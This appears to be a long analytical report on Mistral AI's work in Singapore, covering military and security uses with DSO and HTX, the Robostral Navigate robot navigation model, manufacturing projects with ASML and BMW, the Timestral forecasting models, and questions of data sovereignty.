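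Power is limited too. A small drone with a 75 watt-hour battery and motors that draw 150 watts could fly for 30 minutes. A computer that draws another 25 watts would cut this to about 26 minutes and produce heat that the drone has to get rid of. The problem is worst for small aircraft, because larger vehicles have more room for batteries and cooling.

A drone could avoid both limits by sending queries to a large model on the ground, but hills and buildings can block the radio link, and in wartime an enemy may jam it or use the signals to locate the drone. The onboard model therefore has to work without help from a larger one. Carrying the model onboard also creates a security risk, because an enemy that recovers a crashed drone may recover the model too. Encryption would help, but DSO would be wise to keep secret material out of the training data for these models.

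### Who is responsible for what the AI does?

Singapore has had four national principles for military AI since 2021. According to its submission to the United Nations, such AI should be responsible, reliable, robust and safe. "Responsible" means that each system has a well-defined intended use and both developers and users are responsible for the outcomes. "Reliable" means that systems are tested to a level that suits their intended use, have as little unintended bias as possible and produce consistent output. "Robust" covers protection against hackers and other attackers, as well as good records of how the system was developed. "Safe" extends to the people and equipment around the system.

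Some of these principles are hard to apply to language models. A general model will attempt almost any request, so its intended use is hard to define, although a model on a search drone has a narrower job. Consistency is also difficult, because a model that chooses its words partly at random can answer the same question differently twice. Always choosing the most likely token largely solves that problem, but rewording the question slightly can still change the answer. Good records can show how DSO trained a model, but not why the model chose one route over another.

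The ministers have been clear that people must stay responsible. In 2024 Ng Eng Hen, then defence minister, endorsed an international blueprint for military AI that Singapore had helped to prepare, and listed accountability for outcomes first among Singapore's own principles (Ng (2024), *Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*). Under the blueprint, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, humans remain responsible and accountable for their use of AI and its effects, and can never transfer that responsibility.

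His successor, Chan Chun Sing, said on 24 June 2026 that AI can speed up understanding information, identifying targets and choosing weapons for them, according to Tamil Murasu (2026), a Tamil-language newspaper in Singapore. But he insisted that humans must remain part of every military operation and warned against handing responsibility to an algorithm that nobody understands.

That commitment is weaker than it may sound, because a human can be part of an operation by approving each strike, supervising twenty drones at once or setting the mission the day before. An officer with ten seconds to approve a target chosen by a model is formally in control, but will find it hard to do more than trust the model. As AI speeds up the rest of the process, the officer comes under more pressure to keep up.

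Singapore supports talks in a United Nations expert group on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. In *Disarmament*, Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says it hopes states will agree on the elements of an instrument to govern these weapons, but it does not call for a ban. It also affirms that international humanitarian law applies to their use. Ng acknowledged the main obstacle in 2024, when he said that all countries will want to use AI as much as they can to gain an edge over their adversaries, according to MINDEF's *Dr Ng*.

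Human control becomes a more pressing issue in DSO's second phase because the models have to work where the radio link may fail, and operators can't approve a drone's actions without a link. Neither DSO nor Mistral has said that these models will control weapons, and the work may well be limited to tasks such as search and surveillance. For such tasks, commanders could set limits before take-off on where the drone may fly and when it must turn back. For an armed drone, the safest rule would be to prohibit firing after contact is lost, but Singapore's four principles don't include such a rule.

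The principles also leave open how developers should share responsibility when one of them is a foreign company. If a model that DSO and Mistral built misreads a report and a commander acts on it, the fault could come from Mistral's training methods, DSO's data or the commander's failure to check. GovInsider's *Singapore’s defence sector sees more coordinated efforts in AI and cybersecurity* reports that DSTA is working with companies and universities on ways to verify and validate autonomous systems, which should catch some of these errors before anyone relies on the models. In a July 2026 speech, MINDEF (2026) still treated accountability as an open problem, asking who is accountable, and how to design for accountability, "as we automate more and more".

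## What is Mistral's robotics work, and how far has it got?

Mistral's main published result in robotics is Robostral Navigate, a model that steers a robot through an unfamiliar building using a written instruction and one colour camera. In simulated buildings it reaches the right place about three times out of four. Mistral has also run it on real robots but has published no success rate for them. HTX also wants robots that can fetch things, which this model can't do.

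Mistral's robotics work is in embodied AI, which is AI that perceives and acts through a physical machine such as a robot. The machine's movements determine what it sees next, so one wrong turn can take it somewhere its training didn't cover, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

Mistral released the model, its first for robots, on 8 July 2026. *Mistral launches first robotics model in physical AI push* (Marchandon, 2026) reports that the start-up Genesis AI, also a Paris company, had unveiled a broader model some months earlier that can handle objects as well as navigate.

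### From words to motors

Majumdar, Sooriyarachchi, Tibi and colleagues (2026), in *Robostral Navigate*, describe a system of three programs that run at different speeds:

| Program | What it receives | What it produces | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robostral Navigate (8 billion parameters) | the instruction and the camera images so far | the next place to go | every 2 seconds |
| Path model (121 million parameters) | that place, the image in which the large model chose it, the current image, and the robot's height and radius | small movements for the next second | 10 times a second |
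| Motor controller (different for each robot) | those movements | motor commands | 100 times a second |

The large model is a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. It mainly works by pointing. When the next destination is in view, it produces five numbers:

(u, v, Δx, Δy, Δθ)

Here u and v are the position of the destination in the camera image, Δx and Δy are the distances to travel forwards and sideways, and Δθ is how far the robot should have turned by the time it arrives. If the destination is out of view, perhaps because the robot has to turn round, the model gives only Δx, Δy and Δθ. It can also produce a stop command.

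Pointing makes it easier to move the model from one robot to another, because an instruction to go to a particular doorway means the same thing whatever lens the camera has. If the model instead told the robot to go 4.2 metres forward, it would have to judge the scale of the picture correctly.

Mistral AI's *Robostral Navigate*, the announcement of the model, gives the example of a robot that has to leave a lobby, follow a corridor, enter a supply room and stop facing the second shelf. The run might go like this:

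1. The robot starts with its back to the exit, so the camera shows only a reception desk. The model can't point at the way out and tells the robot to turn 150 degrees to the left.
2. The camera now shows a doorway with a corridor behind it. The model points to the furthest spot on its route that it can see, perhaps a patch of floor halfway down the corridor.
3. The path model plans a second of movement towards that spot, and the motor controller turns the plan into commands for the wheels or legs.
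4. Someone steps out of an office. The large model may not choose again for nearly two seconds, but the path model checks a new image every tenth of a second and steers round the person.
5. The robot reaches a row of doors. It has no map, so the model has to recognise the supply room from a sign or from the shelves inside. The earlier images show that the robot has already left the lobby, so the model can tell which part of the instruction comes next.
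6. Inside, the model points to the floor in front of the second shelf, adds the turn needed to face it, and finally gives the stop command.

The path model is a diffusion model. In training, it learns to remove random noise added to good paths. In use, it starts from pure noise and refines it into a path that suits the images and the destination. Each plan has 30 small steps, but the model replaces it long before the robot finishes it, so the robot rarely follows an old plan for long.

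The path model also corrects for the large model's delay. By the time the large model has selected a spot, the robot has moved and the spot is somewhere else in the image. The path model therefore receives both the older image and the current one, so it can locate the spot in the current one.

### Learning in simulated buildings

The team trained the navigation system entirely in simulation. A program chose start and goal points in virtual homes, offices, shops and outdoor areas, then generated the correct route and the images a robot would see on the way. Majumdar and colleagues report about 2.4 million routes in 350,000 scenes. They varied the robot's height from 0.4 to 1.8 metres, its width, and the position and tilt of its camera, so that the model wouldn't depend on one robot design.

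In the first stage, the model learned by imitation. At each step it received the instruction and the images so far, and the training program adjusted it towards the correct next move. The usual way of doing this is wasteful because it processes the first image again for every later step. A route with T steps requires

1 + 2 + … + T = T(T + 1)/2

images. For 43 steps, that is 946 images. The team instead put the whole route into one training sequence and processed each image once, which takes 43 images, or 22 times fewer. The saving the team reports, measured in tokens, is also 22-fold, and it cut training from months to days.

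A sequence that covers the whole route also contains the correct answers for earlier steps. If the right answer two seconds ago was the far end of the corridor, it probably still is, and the model could learn to copy it without using the image. A real robot has no correct answers to copy, so the team blocked the model's attention to earlier answers while leaving the earlier images visible.

Imitation has another weakness. The example routes are all shortest paths, so they never show a robot that has entered the wrong room and has to find its way out. The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks in the simulator and receives a score. The score for each attempt was

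reward = −max(2, d)

where d is the walking distance in metres between the place the robot stops and its goal. Stopping 8 metres away scores −8, but stopping 2 metres away and stopping on the exact spot both score −2. The robot therefore gains nothing by shuffling about near the goal and learns to stop.

The training method, CISPO, compares attempts at the same task. If four attempts end 1, 2, 4 and 8 metres from the goal, they score −2, −2, −4 and −8, an average of −4. Training then makes the choices in the first two attempts more likely and those in the last one less likely. The team used 35,000 tasks that the model often failed after the first stage, since it had little to learn from tasks it could already do.

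Reinforcement learning raised the success rate in unfamiliar buildings from 73.4% to 77.4%. On 8 July, Mistral AI had announced a score of 76.6%, along with much smaller training figures of 400,000 routes in 6,000 scenes. It credited reinforcement learning with 3.2 points of that score, which again leaves 73.4% for imitation alone. The later 0.8-point gain therefore seems to come from more reinforcement learning rather than from the larger collection of routes.

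### How well it navigates

The main test, R2R-CE, places a simulated robot in a photorealistic building and gives it a written route to follow. The robot succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the goal. RxR-CE works in the same way but has longer routes and instructions. These are the success rates in buildings that were not in the training data, in per cent:

| System | Sensors | R2R-CE | RxR-CE |
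|---|---|---|---|
| Robostral Navigate | one camera | 77.4 | 75.1 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B | depth sensor or several cameras | 72.1 | 76.5 |
| OmniNav | depth sensor or several cameras | 69.5 | 73.6 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-4B | one camera | 66.9 | 71.3 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B | one camera | 65.7 | 73.4 |
| StreamVLN | one camera | 56.9 | 52.9 |

Mistral has a large lead on R2R-CE, even over systems with better sensors. But on the longer routes, it is less than two points ahead of the best single-camera rival, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with extra sensors beats it. Mistral scores 74.2% on the R2R-CE measure that combines success with path length, which means its successful runs were on average only about 4% longer than the shortest possible path.

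The model also performs well in unfamiliar buildings. It scored 79.4% in buildings from its training data, only two points more than in unfamiliar ones. The Decoder's *Mistral enters robotics with Robostral Navigate, an 8B model that steers robots* reports 79.4% as the score for unknown environments, but that score was 76.6% at the time.

A robot that fails more than one trip in five would still need close supervision in a hospital or a prison. In about 4% of the R2R-CE runs, the robot came within 3 metres of the goal but then stopped more than 3 metres away. The 3-metre limit is also generous, because a robot that stops in the corridor can pass even if its goal is just inside a supply room.

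The tests leave out much of what makes real buildings difficult to navigate. Majumdar and colleagues replaced the path model with the simulator's own pathfinder, which knows where the walls and furniture are. The scores measure how well the large model chooses destinations, but not whether the full system avoids furniture or people on the way there.

Most simulators also pause while a model computes its next move. Le Fil Robotique's *RTNav* (2026) describes research in which leading methods for robots searching for objects in unknown places did clearly worse once their computing time counted. Mistral's design should be affected less than most, since the fast path model keeps the robot moving between decisions. Nobody has published a test of Robostral Navigate that counts computing time.

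The evidence from real robots consists of demonstrations. Mistral's video shows a robot following one long instruction through a working office with people in it. The team also ran the same two models on the Galaxea R1, which has a humanlike upper body, and the much smaller Hiwonder JetAuto, changing only the motor controller. That is good evidence that the system can be transferred between robots, but weak evidence of reliability without a count of attempts and failures.

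Both of these robots have wheels. Mistral AI says the model also runs on legged and flying robots, but the numbers it produces describe movement across a floor and don't include height. A drone could use it at a fixed altitude but would need something more to follow an instruction to fly up to the third-floor window. ASEAN TechSec reports that DSTA and Mistral plan to fine-tune vision-language models for drones, and height would be an obvious addition.

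### What one camera can and can't do

Many navigation systems use depth sensors, such as laser scanners, or follow a map made in advance. Each extra sensor costs money, needs calibration and excludes robots without it. Almost every robot has a colour camera, so a company with three makes of robot could in principle use one camera-based model for all of them.

Navigating without a map matters more in emergencies than in jobs like hotel delivery, where a robot can spend its first day mapping the building. A robot sent into a factory after an explosion can't do that, and any older map may show walls that are no longer there.

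The main weakness of a single camera is distance. On a flat floor, the distance to a spot follows from simple geometry:

distance = h / tan φ

where h is the height of the camera and φ is the angle of the spot below the horizon. For a camera 1.2 metres up and an angle of 10 degrees, the distance is 6.8 metres. But the path model receives the robot's height, not the camera's, and in training the camera sat anywhere between 70% and 100% of the way up. With the camera at 70%, the same spot would be only 4.8 metres away. The error shrinks as the robot gets closer and looks again, which is good enough for crossing a lobby but risky beside a staircase.

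A forward-facing camera also misses whatever is beside or behind the robot. The model uses earlier images, so it may account for a pillar the robot has just passed, but not for a trolley that someone has since pushed alongside. *MM-Nav* (2025), which presents a system with an all-round view, argues that front-view methods are hard to use in demanding settings, partly because the usual navigation data comes from fairly spacious places. It also says that training on simulated images carries over imperfectly to reality.

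Any colour camera works poorly in smoke and darkness and can miss glass doors. HTX wants robots for chemical leaks and blast sites, so they will probably need thermal cameras or depth sensors too, whichever model steers them. The low cost of a single camera therefore matters more to a warehouse with fifty robots than to HTX.

### What HTX wants from robots

The November 2025 memorandum between HTX and Mistral set three aims for embodied AI: robots should understand commands in ordinary language, find their way through unfamiliar urban places, and retrieve objects in unmapped areas. HTX said it "will gain" these capabilities. Mistral was more cautious, and FCC Singapore's *Mistral AI Announces Strengthened Collaboration with HTX to Advance AI for Security* says the two partners "will explore" them as research. In the April 2026 master agreement, HTX and Mistral also agreed to put AI into humanoid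 and other robots.

Robostral Navigate makes substantial progress towards the first two aims, at least indoors and in simulation. Mistral hasn't said whether HTX uses it. A city street would be harder than an office because of traffic and rain, although the training data included some outdoor scenes.

Fetching is much further off. Suppose an officer asks a robot to bring a gas detector from a store room. The robot has to find the room, recognise the detector, reach for it, grip it without dropping or crushing it, and carry it back. Robostral Navigate covers the two journeys. Even there, stopping 3 metres from a shelf passes the test but leaves the detector far out of reach of a robot's arm. If each journey succeeds 77.4% of the time and the robot grasps the object in 80% of attempts, an optimistic assumption, the whole job succeeds in

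0.774 × 0.80 × 0.774 ≈ 48%

of cases. Real failures aren't independent, and a robot can often try again, but a chain of fairly reliable steps can easily produce an unreliable result.

HTX has proceeded with its own robots, and demonstrated a humanoid when it announced its robotics centre in May 2025. According to the Singaporean news site Stomp, an operator wore a suit that let the robot copy his or her movements in real time, and a virtual-reality headset that showed the view from the robot's cameras. Because the operator made the decisions, the demonstration showed the robot's physical abilities but not how well AI could control it. Teo said at the event that the services' existing robots were pre-programmed and that the centre would develop ones that can act on their own.

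The Home Team Humanoid Robotics Centre opened on 30 September 2026, some months later than planned, with 100 million Singapore dollars in funding. In *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028*, Sun (2026) describes a site of 29,000 square feet (about 2,700 square metres) with a mock prison cell, part of a chemical plant and a blast scene with debris. At the opening, humanoid robots turned a wheel, examined the blast scene and contained a simulated chemical leak. Sun doesn't say whether the robots acted on their own or whose software they used, so the event isn't evidence of what Mistral's models can do.

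The timetable has changed too. Sun (2025), in *Home Team Humanoid Robots to be Deployed by Mid-2027*, reported that remote-controlled robots could start work by mid-2027 and that autonomous ones would follow from 2029. At the opening, Edwin Tong, the second minister for home affairs, said AI-powered robots would work alongside officers in real operations by 2028. If he meant remote-controlled robots with some AI assistance, the plan has slipped. If he meant autonomous ones, HTX now expects them a year earlier, which seems ambitious for jobs such as searching prison cells.

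Mistral is also one of several partners. The centre works with the American companies FieldAI and General Robotics, and at the opening it signed a memorandum with ST Engineering. Chin Zhihao, a deputy director of robotics at HTX, told Sun that the agency doesn't want to be "locked in to a specific platform or model" because the technology changes so fast. Having Robostral Navigate point at destinations suits that policy, because HTX could replace it with another model that does the same and keep the rest of the system.

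### Why the robot should carry its own model

Operators usually give three reasons for running a model on the robot itself, which are delay, lost connections and privacy.

The large model makes a decision only every two seconds, so an extra fifth of a second of network delay would hardly be noticeable. The path model and the motor controller must respond faster, because a robot moving at 1 metre a second covers 20 centimetres in a fifth of a second, enough to hit someone who has stepped in front of it. At two bytes per parameter, the path model takes up only about 240 megabytes, so it fits easily on the robot even if the large model doesn't.

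Lost connections are a better reason to put the large model on board as well. Radio signals fade in basements, lift shafts and buildings with thick concrete walls, where HTX would most like to send a robot instead of an officer. A robot that loses contact with the large model in a corridor can still reach the last destination it received, but then it has to stop and wait, which is dangerous if it is blocking an escape route.

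Keeping images private may matter most to HTX, since a robot in a prison or at a crime scene films inmates, victims and evidence. With the model on board, the robot can navigate without sending those images elsewhere. Officers will probably still want a live video feed to supervise the robot, but HTX can send it over its own network without sharing it with any supplier. HTX could protect the images equally well by running the large model on its own servers, but the robot couldn't use that model when the connection failed.

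A robot's computer can probably run a model of this size. Jetson AI Lab's *Ministral 3 8B Instruct* explains how to run another Mistral model with 8 billion parameters, which also accepts images, on Nvidia's Jetson computers for robots. That model stores each parameter in one byte, twice the space used by a four-bit model. An onboard computer that generates 25 tokens a second with a four-bit model of this size would therefore run it at about half that speed, generating 25 tokens in each two-second cycle. That is just about enough for five numbers and the commas between them, although processing each new image also takes time.

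Majumdar and colleagues don't say whether the large model ran on the two robots in their demonstrations or on a nearby computer. Buyers have reason to ask, because a robot that needs a powerful server within radio range loses much of the advantage of a small model.

### What happens in Singapore

HTX's part of the work is clearly in Singapore. Its robotics centre is in the one-north research district, and it trains its robots' AI on NGINE, its own computing system. Sun reports that HTX recently added Nvidia's GB300 chips to NGINE, which will let it train larger models for robots. The centre can also record people's movements and collect data from its mock cell and mock chemical plant. Mistral's simulated homes and offices include no such settings, so this data may be the most useful thing HTX can offer a partner.

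It is much less clear where Mistral does its part. Mistral AI says it built Robostral Navigate in-house, and the paper lists 14 core contributors but not where they work. The model came out four months before the hub opened, so it wasn't built there, though some of the staff already in Singapore may have helped.

Robotics is one of the hub's three fields, and Le Monde Informatique lists it among Mistral's main hiring areas. Mistral will have to compete for robotics staff, since Nvidia is also setting up an embodied AI laboratory in Singapore, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Nvidia boosts Singapore’s embodied AI capabilities*. Mistral hasn't announced a robotics model from the Singapore office, or a trial there in which one of its models controls an HTX robot.

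## What does the hub offer high-tech manufacturers?

Mistral offers manufacturers custom models that help engineers design products, diagnose broken machines and catch defects. High-tech manufacturing is one of the Singapore hub's three fields, but Mistral has not named a factory there as a client. Its documented projects are mostly with large European companies, and the clearest measured result comes from ASML, which makes chip-printing machines and is a major Mistral shareholder.

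Mistral's *Customers* page lists 42 customer stories. The Singaporean ones are about DSO, HTX and the Ministry of Defence. The only story about manufacturing in Asia is on NAVER Cloud, a South Korean company that sells computing services. Mitchell reports that Mistral's arrangements with HTX, Singtel, NCS and ST Engineering are aimed at manufacturing and six other sectors, including finance and healthcare. These are markets the partners hope to reach rather than existing clients.

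### Why Singapore?

Manufacturing makes up roughly a fifth of Singapore's economy, and chips are a large part of it. But Geoff Soon explained the choice of location to Young by pointing to the talent that multinational manufacturers have built up there. An engineer with ten years in a chip factory knows which alarms technicians can safely ignore, which is hard to learn from a manual.

Selling to the same factories may be harder, because multinationals often choose their software at head office. Mistral's contracts in Europe could then matter more to its business in Singapore than the hub does. Local manufacturers will also have help from Nvidia's new laboratory in Singapore, which the Economic Development Board (EDB) says will work with industry and is meant to strengthen the country's advantage in manufacturing.

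### Finding the fault in a stopped machine

The agreement ASML (2025) announced with Mistral covers ASML's products, research and operations. One of the first uses was fault diagnosis. ASML's machines generate terabytes of data, and a chip factory loses production while one is down. An ASML profile of one of its engineers shows how people diagnose faults now. He studies the machine's data remotely while colleagues work on the machine at the customer's site, and he asks for more time on it only when he can justify it.

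ASML (2026) reports that in early pilots with Mistral, AI used error logs and service records to find "certain sub-system errors" more than 70% faster and as accurately as engineers did. Mistral shortens this on its *Manufacturing* page to "ASML is identifying sub-system errors 70% faster", which leaves out that these were pilots and covered only some errors.

The figure is also ambiguous. A four-hour diagnosis would take 1.2 hours if the figure means 70% less time, or about 2.4 hours if it means 70% more speed. Diagnosis is also only part of a stoppage. If a machine is down for ten hours, with four spent on diagnosis and six on fetching and fitting a part, the larger reduction would get it running 2.8 hours sooner.

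ASML describes the data and the result but not how the system works. A system of this kind might handle a stoppage as follows:

1. Software cuts the logs down. A terabyte of text is about 250 billion tokens, and even Mistral Large 4 can take in only a million at once. The software keeps the minutes before the stop and merges repeated messages.
2. A search of the service records finds 40 earlier stops with the same pattern of errors, along with the cause that technicians eventually confirmed.
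3. The model looks for a detail that separates the causes. In this case, the cooling water warmed up shortly before the machine stopped.
4. The technician receives the likeliest cause, the log lines and past reports that support it, and a quick test to confirm it.

Suppose the 40 earlier stops divide up like this:

| Confirmed cause | Earlier stops | Stops where the water warmed first |
|---|---|---|
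| Faulty sensor | 26 | 2 |
| Worn pump | 10 | 9 |
| Stuck valve | 4 | 1 |

The sensor was the cause in 26 of the 40 cases with this error pattern, or 65%. But in the 12 earlier stops where the water warmed up first, the pump was the cause in nine, or 75%. The system should therefore recommend measuring the pump's flow before replacing anything. It should also mention the sensor, which still has a one in six chance of being the cause.

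Once the technician confirms the fault, the case goes into the service records and improves the next diagnosis. This is the "learning loop" that Mistral tells customers to keep for themselves. It only works if technicians write down what they found, because the model can learn very little from a record like "replaced part, machine OK".

### Drawing and inspecting chip patterns

ASML and Mistral are also working on the step that prepares a chip design for printing. A lithography machine shines light through or off a patterned plate called a reticle. The features are so small that the light distorts them, and a square corner on the reticle comes out rounded on the chip. Engineers compensate by changing the reticle's pattern in advance, a method called optical proximity correction.

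ASML has used AI for these corrections for more than a decade. It wants to reach good corrections faster by working with Mistral. In January 2026, it finished an early validation with a customer of its first generative AI tool for this purpose. It has published no figures from that test.

The two companies are also trying to speed up inspection with electron beams, which show very fine detail but scan slowly. AI can clean up a quick, noisy image and suggest where to look next, so each chip takes less time to inspect. But a model trained to produce clean images could also remove a real defect from the image. ASML says inspection remains accurate but again gives no numbers.

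### Predicting a car crash in seconds

BMW's project with Mistral is about design. Carmakers simulate thousands of crashes before they crash a real prototype. The software divides the car into millions of small pieces and calculates how each one moves and bends. A frontal crash lasts about a tenth of a second, and the software typically advances by about a microsecond at a time, so it repeats the calculation some 100,000 times.

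BMW runs thousands of these simulations a week and has an archive of more than a petabyte, or a million gigabytes, according to Quartz (2026). It wants to train what it calls Large Industry Models on the archive. Mistral's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026) describes them as multimodal reasoning models for engineering data, but gives only the project's aims and no results. BMW is already considering the approach for aerodynamics, robotics and production, according to Auffray, in *Sur l’IA industrielle, BMW repense l’analyse des crash tests*.

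Mistral bought Emmi AI in May 2026 for its expertise in such work, which Mistral calls physics AI. A physics model learns from finished simulations to predict the result directly from an object's shape and the forces on it. This takes seconds on a single GPU, while conventional software takes hours or weeks. Mistral (2026) says engineers should still use conventional software to verify designs and to handle unusual cases.

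In December 2026 Mistral presented its first such model, Mistral Crash Dynamics, or Crashtral. Mistral trained it on 40,000 simulated crashes of eight vehicles, and the largest version has 1.5 billion parameters. The model groups neighbouring pieces of the car, which reduces millions of points to a few thousand tokens. A transformer compares tokens in pairs, so 20 million points would take 4 × 10^14 comparisons if each point were a token, while 4,000 tokens take 1.6 × 10^7, or 25 million times fewer.

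A model that needs ten seconds per simulation can test 60,000 designs in a week, while a computing cluster that needs ten hours can test about 17. Mistral says Crashtral's predictions are accurate to within millimetres and that the model adapts to new conditions with little data. To handle a car divided into smaller pieces than any it had trained on, Crashtral needed one-eighteenth as much data as a model trained from scratch.

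Crashtral covers only frontal impacts, and eight vehicles are a small sample from which to generalise to all cars. It learned from simulations, so it also reproduces their errors. Mistral sensibly suggests using it to screen many designs quickly, then simulating and physically testing the best ones. Mistral plans to release the weights in January 2027, and outside engineers will then be able to check its accuracy.

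Few manufacturers in Singapore design cars, so the more relevant uses are those Mistral lists for electronics, such as predicting how heat spreads through a chip and its packaging. Mistral has published no comparable results for these uses.

### Common tests with Nvidia

Buyers of physics models currently have to rely heavily on the seller's own tests. In October 2026 Mistral and Nvidia announced plans to develop open datasets and public benchmarks for such models. They also plan tests for AI agents that use engineering software. An agent would have to complete a multi-step task, such as turning a drawing into a working simulation, and the test would measure whether the result was technically correct, how long it took and what it cost.

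Mistral will contribute Mistral Large 4 and its physics models, and Nvidia will contribute its software for fast simulation and three-dimensional scenes. The announcement contains plans rather than measured results. Both companies profit if engineers switch to AI, so it would help if university or industry groups chose some of the test problems. Open data would at least let competitors show where a benchmark is too easy.

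### Forecasting what a sensor should read

Factories also collect time series, which are measurements repeated over time, such as the temperature of a pump every minute. On 15 October 2026 Mistral released Timestral, a family of four models that forecast such series. They have between 5 million and 209 million parameters, far fewer than a typical language model, so they run efficiently without a GPU. A factory could run one on a cheap computer next to the machine being measured.

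The models can take related information into account, including information known in advance, such as next week's production schedule. They also predict a range of likely values instead of a single number, which helps to spot faults. If the model predicts that a pump will stay between 61 and 65 degrees and it reaches 71, something may be wrong. Mistral suggests time-series models to manufacturers for this purpose. The carmaker Stellantis has been evaluating Mistral's technology for detecting production anomalies as they happen, though this may not involve Timestral.

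If the range should contain 98% of normal readings, a sensor that reports every minute will produce about 29 false alarms a day. Waiting for three unusual readings in a row would cut this to about one every three months if the errors were independent, but in practice they tend to come in clusters. The alarm may also miss slow wear. If a pump warms by a tenth of a degree each week, the forecast rises with it and the alarm may never go off.

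Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026) reports that the largest model ranks first on the field's three main public benchmarks. The lead is very small. A common measure of forecasts is the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE:

MASE = average of |y_t − ŷ_t| / average of |y_t − y_(t−m)|

Here y_t is the actual value at time t and ŷ_t is the forecast. The denominator is the error, measured on past data, of a simple method that repeats the value from m steps earlier, such as the same hour yesterday. A score of 0.7 means the model's errors are 70% as large as that method's. The pseudonymous developer slabb (2026) points out in *Mistral's Timestral is #1 by 0.003 MASE* that Mistral leads its own table by just 0.003.

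slabb also tested three of the models on recent weather in Paris. With one summer of past data, the largest model did worse than repeating yesterday's value. With three years of data, it beat every simple method by about a third, and a model file of 20 megabytes did as well as the largest one, at 837. Weather is not a factory, but the test suggests that a manufacturer should start with the smallest model and collect a long history before relying on it. A newly installed machine has no such history.

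### Why manufacturers guard their data

A process recipe is the list of settings for one step in making a product, such as the gases, pressure, temperature and time for etching a layer of a chip. A modern chip takes hundreds of steps, and a company may spend years tuning them. Companies could patent some of their recipes, but patents are public, so many keep recipes as trade secrets instead. The law generally protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. A company that pastes a recipe into a public chatbot could lose both the secret and the legal protection.

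Machine logs are less obviously sensitive, but they can show how much a factory produces, how often it stops and which settings it uses. A competitor could use them to estimate the factory's costs.

This secrecy also explains why general models are of limited use in these factories. They learn mostly from public text, which doesn't include a company's engineering standards, maintenance manuals or yield data (the share of its chips that work). Digital Today, a South Korean news site, says this is why ASML chose a custom model and became an early partner for Mistral's Forge. A plausible but wrong answer about a nanometre-scale process can be very expensive.

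A model trained on secret data can reveal it, because some of the data ends up in the weights. Phoenix, for example, learned to reproduce a good part of the wording of Singapore's statutes. A model trained in the same way on a company's recipes might reveal some of them to anyone who could question it. A small model is also easy to steal, since it fits on a memory stick. The company has to guard the model as carefully as the recipes, which is a strong reason not to leave it with a supplier. Mistral appeals to this worry on its home page, where it lists "process knowledge" first among the things that nobody else should control.

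Keeping everything in-house, however, limits diagnosis, which improves with more cases. One chip factory's solution to a fault could save another a day of searching, and ASML is well placed to pool that experience because it services machines for competing chipmakers. But each chipmaker will want to be sure that a shared model can't reveal its settings to a rival. ASML doesn't say whose logs it used in the pilots with Mistral.

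Staff can also carry secrets between companies. Mistral's engineers work inside their clients' operations, and one who tunes a model for a chip factory this year might work for its competitor the next. The recruits Soon hopes to find among Singapore's manufacturers will also know things their former employers want kept secret. Before letting Mistral's staff in, a factory would be wise to ask which competitors they have worked for and how long they must wait before working for another.

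## What does keeping AI in-house protect, and what does the client still depend on?

A client that runs a Mistral model on its own machines can keep its data from Mistral and go on using the model if Mistral shuts down. It still depends on an outside developer for the next model, on American companies for chips, and on its own staff to keep the system working. Mistral defines sovereign AI as control over data, intelligence, compute and operations, but its offer gives clients much more control over data than over compute.

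### Who can read the data, and who can cut it off?

A language model has to process a question in readable form. Encryption protects the text in storage and on its way to the server, but whoever runs the server could in principle read it while the model processes it. Some newer chips can also encrypt data during processing, but the operator can still switch the service off.

| Where the model runs | Who could read the data | Who could stop the service |
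|---|---|---|
| Mistral's cloud | Mistral, some subcontractors, and authorities with power over them | Mistral, or a government with power over it |
| A regional cloud | the cloud company, and authorities where it operates | the cloud company, or the host government |
| The client's own connected servers | the client's staff, and intruders who break in | the client, or an attacker |
| An air-gapped network | people with physical access | the client, or someone inside the building |

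Mistral's own cloud gives an Asian client the least protection. Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) describes a service that lets customers choose whether Mistral processes their questions in Europe or the United States. The service has no Asian region, so a ministry in Singapore would send every question to another continent. Mistral also allows limited transfers outside the chosen region to sub-processors, which are other companies that handle part of the work.

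The hosted service has a premium tier with guaranteed uptime. The guarantee helps when servers are overloaded but offers little protection against a government order, because the usual remedy for missed uptime is a credit on the bill. Mistral AI says most of its customers instead run its models in their own data centres and cloud environments.

HTX's air-gapped network runs on NGINE, which Mistral AI calls the agency's first enterprise-grade AI infrastructure. HTX required models that could run entirely on this infrastructure, so an American order like the one that cut off two Anthropic models in June 2026 would not have affected Phoenix.

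Mistral AI also describes officers using its technology to summarise social media and sensor feeds in real time, which is hard to do on a network with no outside connection. HTX may run that work on a separate, connected system. It could also use a data diode, a device that lets data into a network but physically can't carry any out. Instructions that an attacker hides in a social media post might still mislead the model, but the diode would prevent the model from sending files to the attacker.

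The air gap also makes faults harder to fix. If Phoenix keeps misreading a customs form, HTX has to either repair the model on its own or reproduce the fault with documents it can safely send to Mistral.

Even when a client trains a model in-house, Mistral's staff may see its data. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models* quotes Elisa Salamanca, Mistral's head of product, as saying that when clients train on their own machines, "we don't see anything of it". That is believable for Mistral's computers, but Mistral also sells clients help with preparing data, and scientists who work alongside their teams. A scientist trying to find out why a model misunderstands crime reports will probably have to read some of them. A security agency therefore still has to vet Mistral's people and control what they take home.

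### What Forge does

Mistral launched Forge, its system for training custom models, in March 2026. An ordinary fine-tuning service takes a file of examples and returns a slightly adjusted model. Forge covers much more of the training process. A hospital group that wanted a model for its own records might use it like this:

1. It collects and cleans its documents, and generates artificial examples where real ones are scarce.
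2. It continues the pretraining of a Mistral model on the whole collection, so that the model learns the hospitals' vocabulary.
3. It fine-tunes the model on examples of good summaries, then uses preference training to teach it which of two summaries doctors like better.
4. It uses reinforcement learning with a score based on the hospitals' own rules, such as never leaving out an allergy.
5. It tests the model on cases it has held back, and repeats the earlier steps as new records arrive.

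Much of the value comes from the data mixtures and settings that Mistral's scientists worked out for the company's own models. VentureBeat reports that Mistral adapted its coding model Codestral for Ericsson, the Swedish telecommunications company, to translate old code written in a language used only inside the company. No general model had been trained on that language. Doing the work by hand took a year, and each engineer first needed six months to learn the system.

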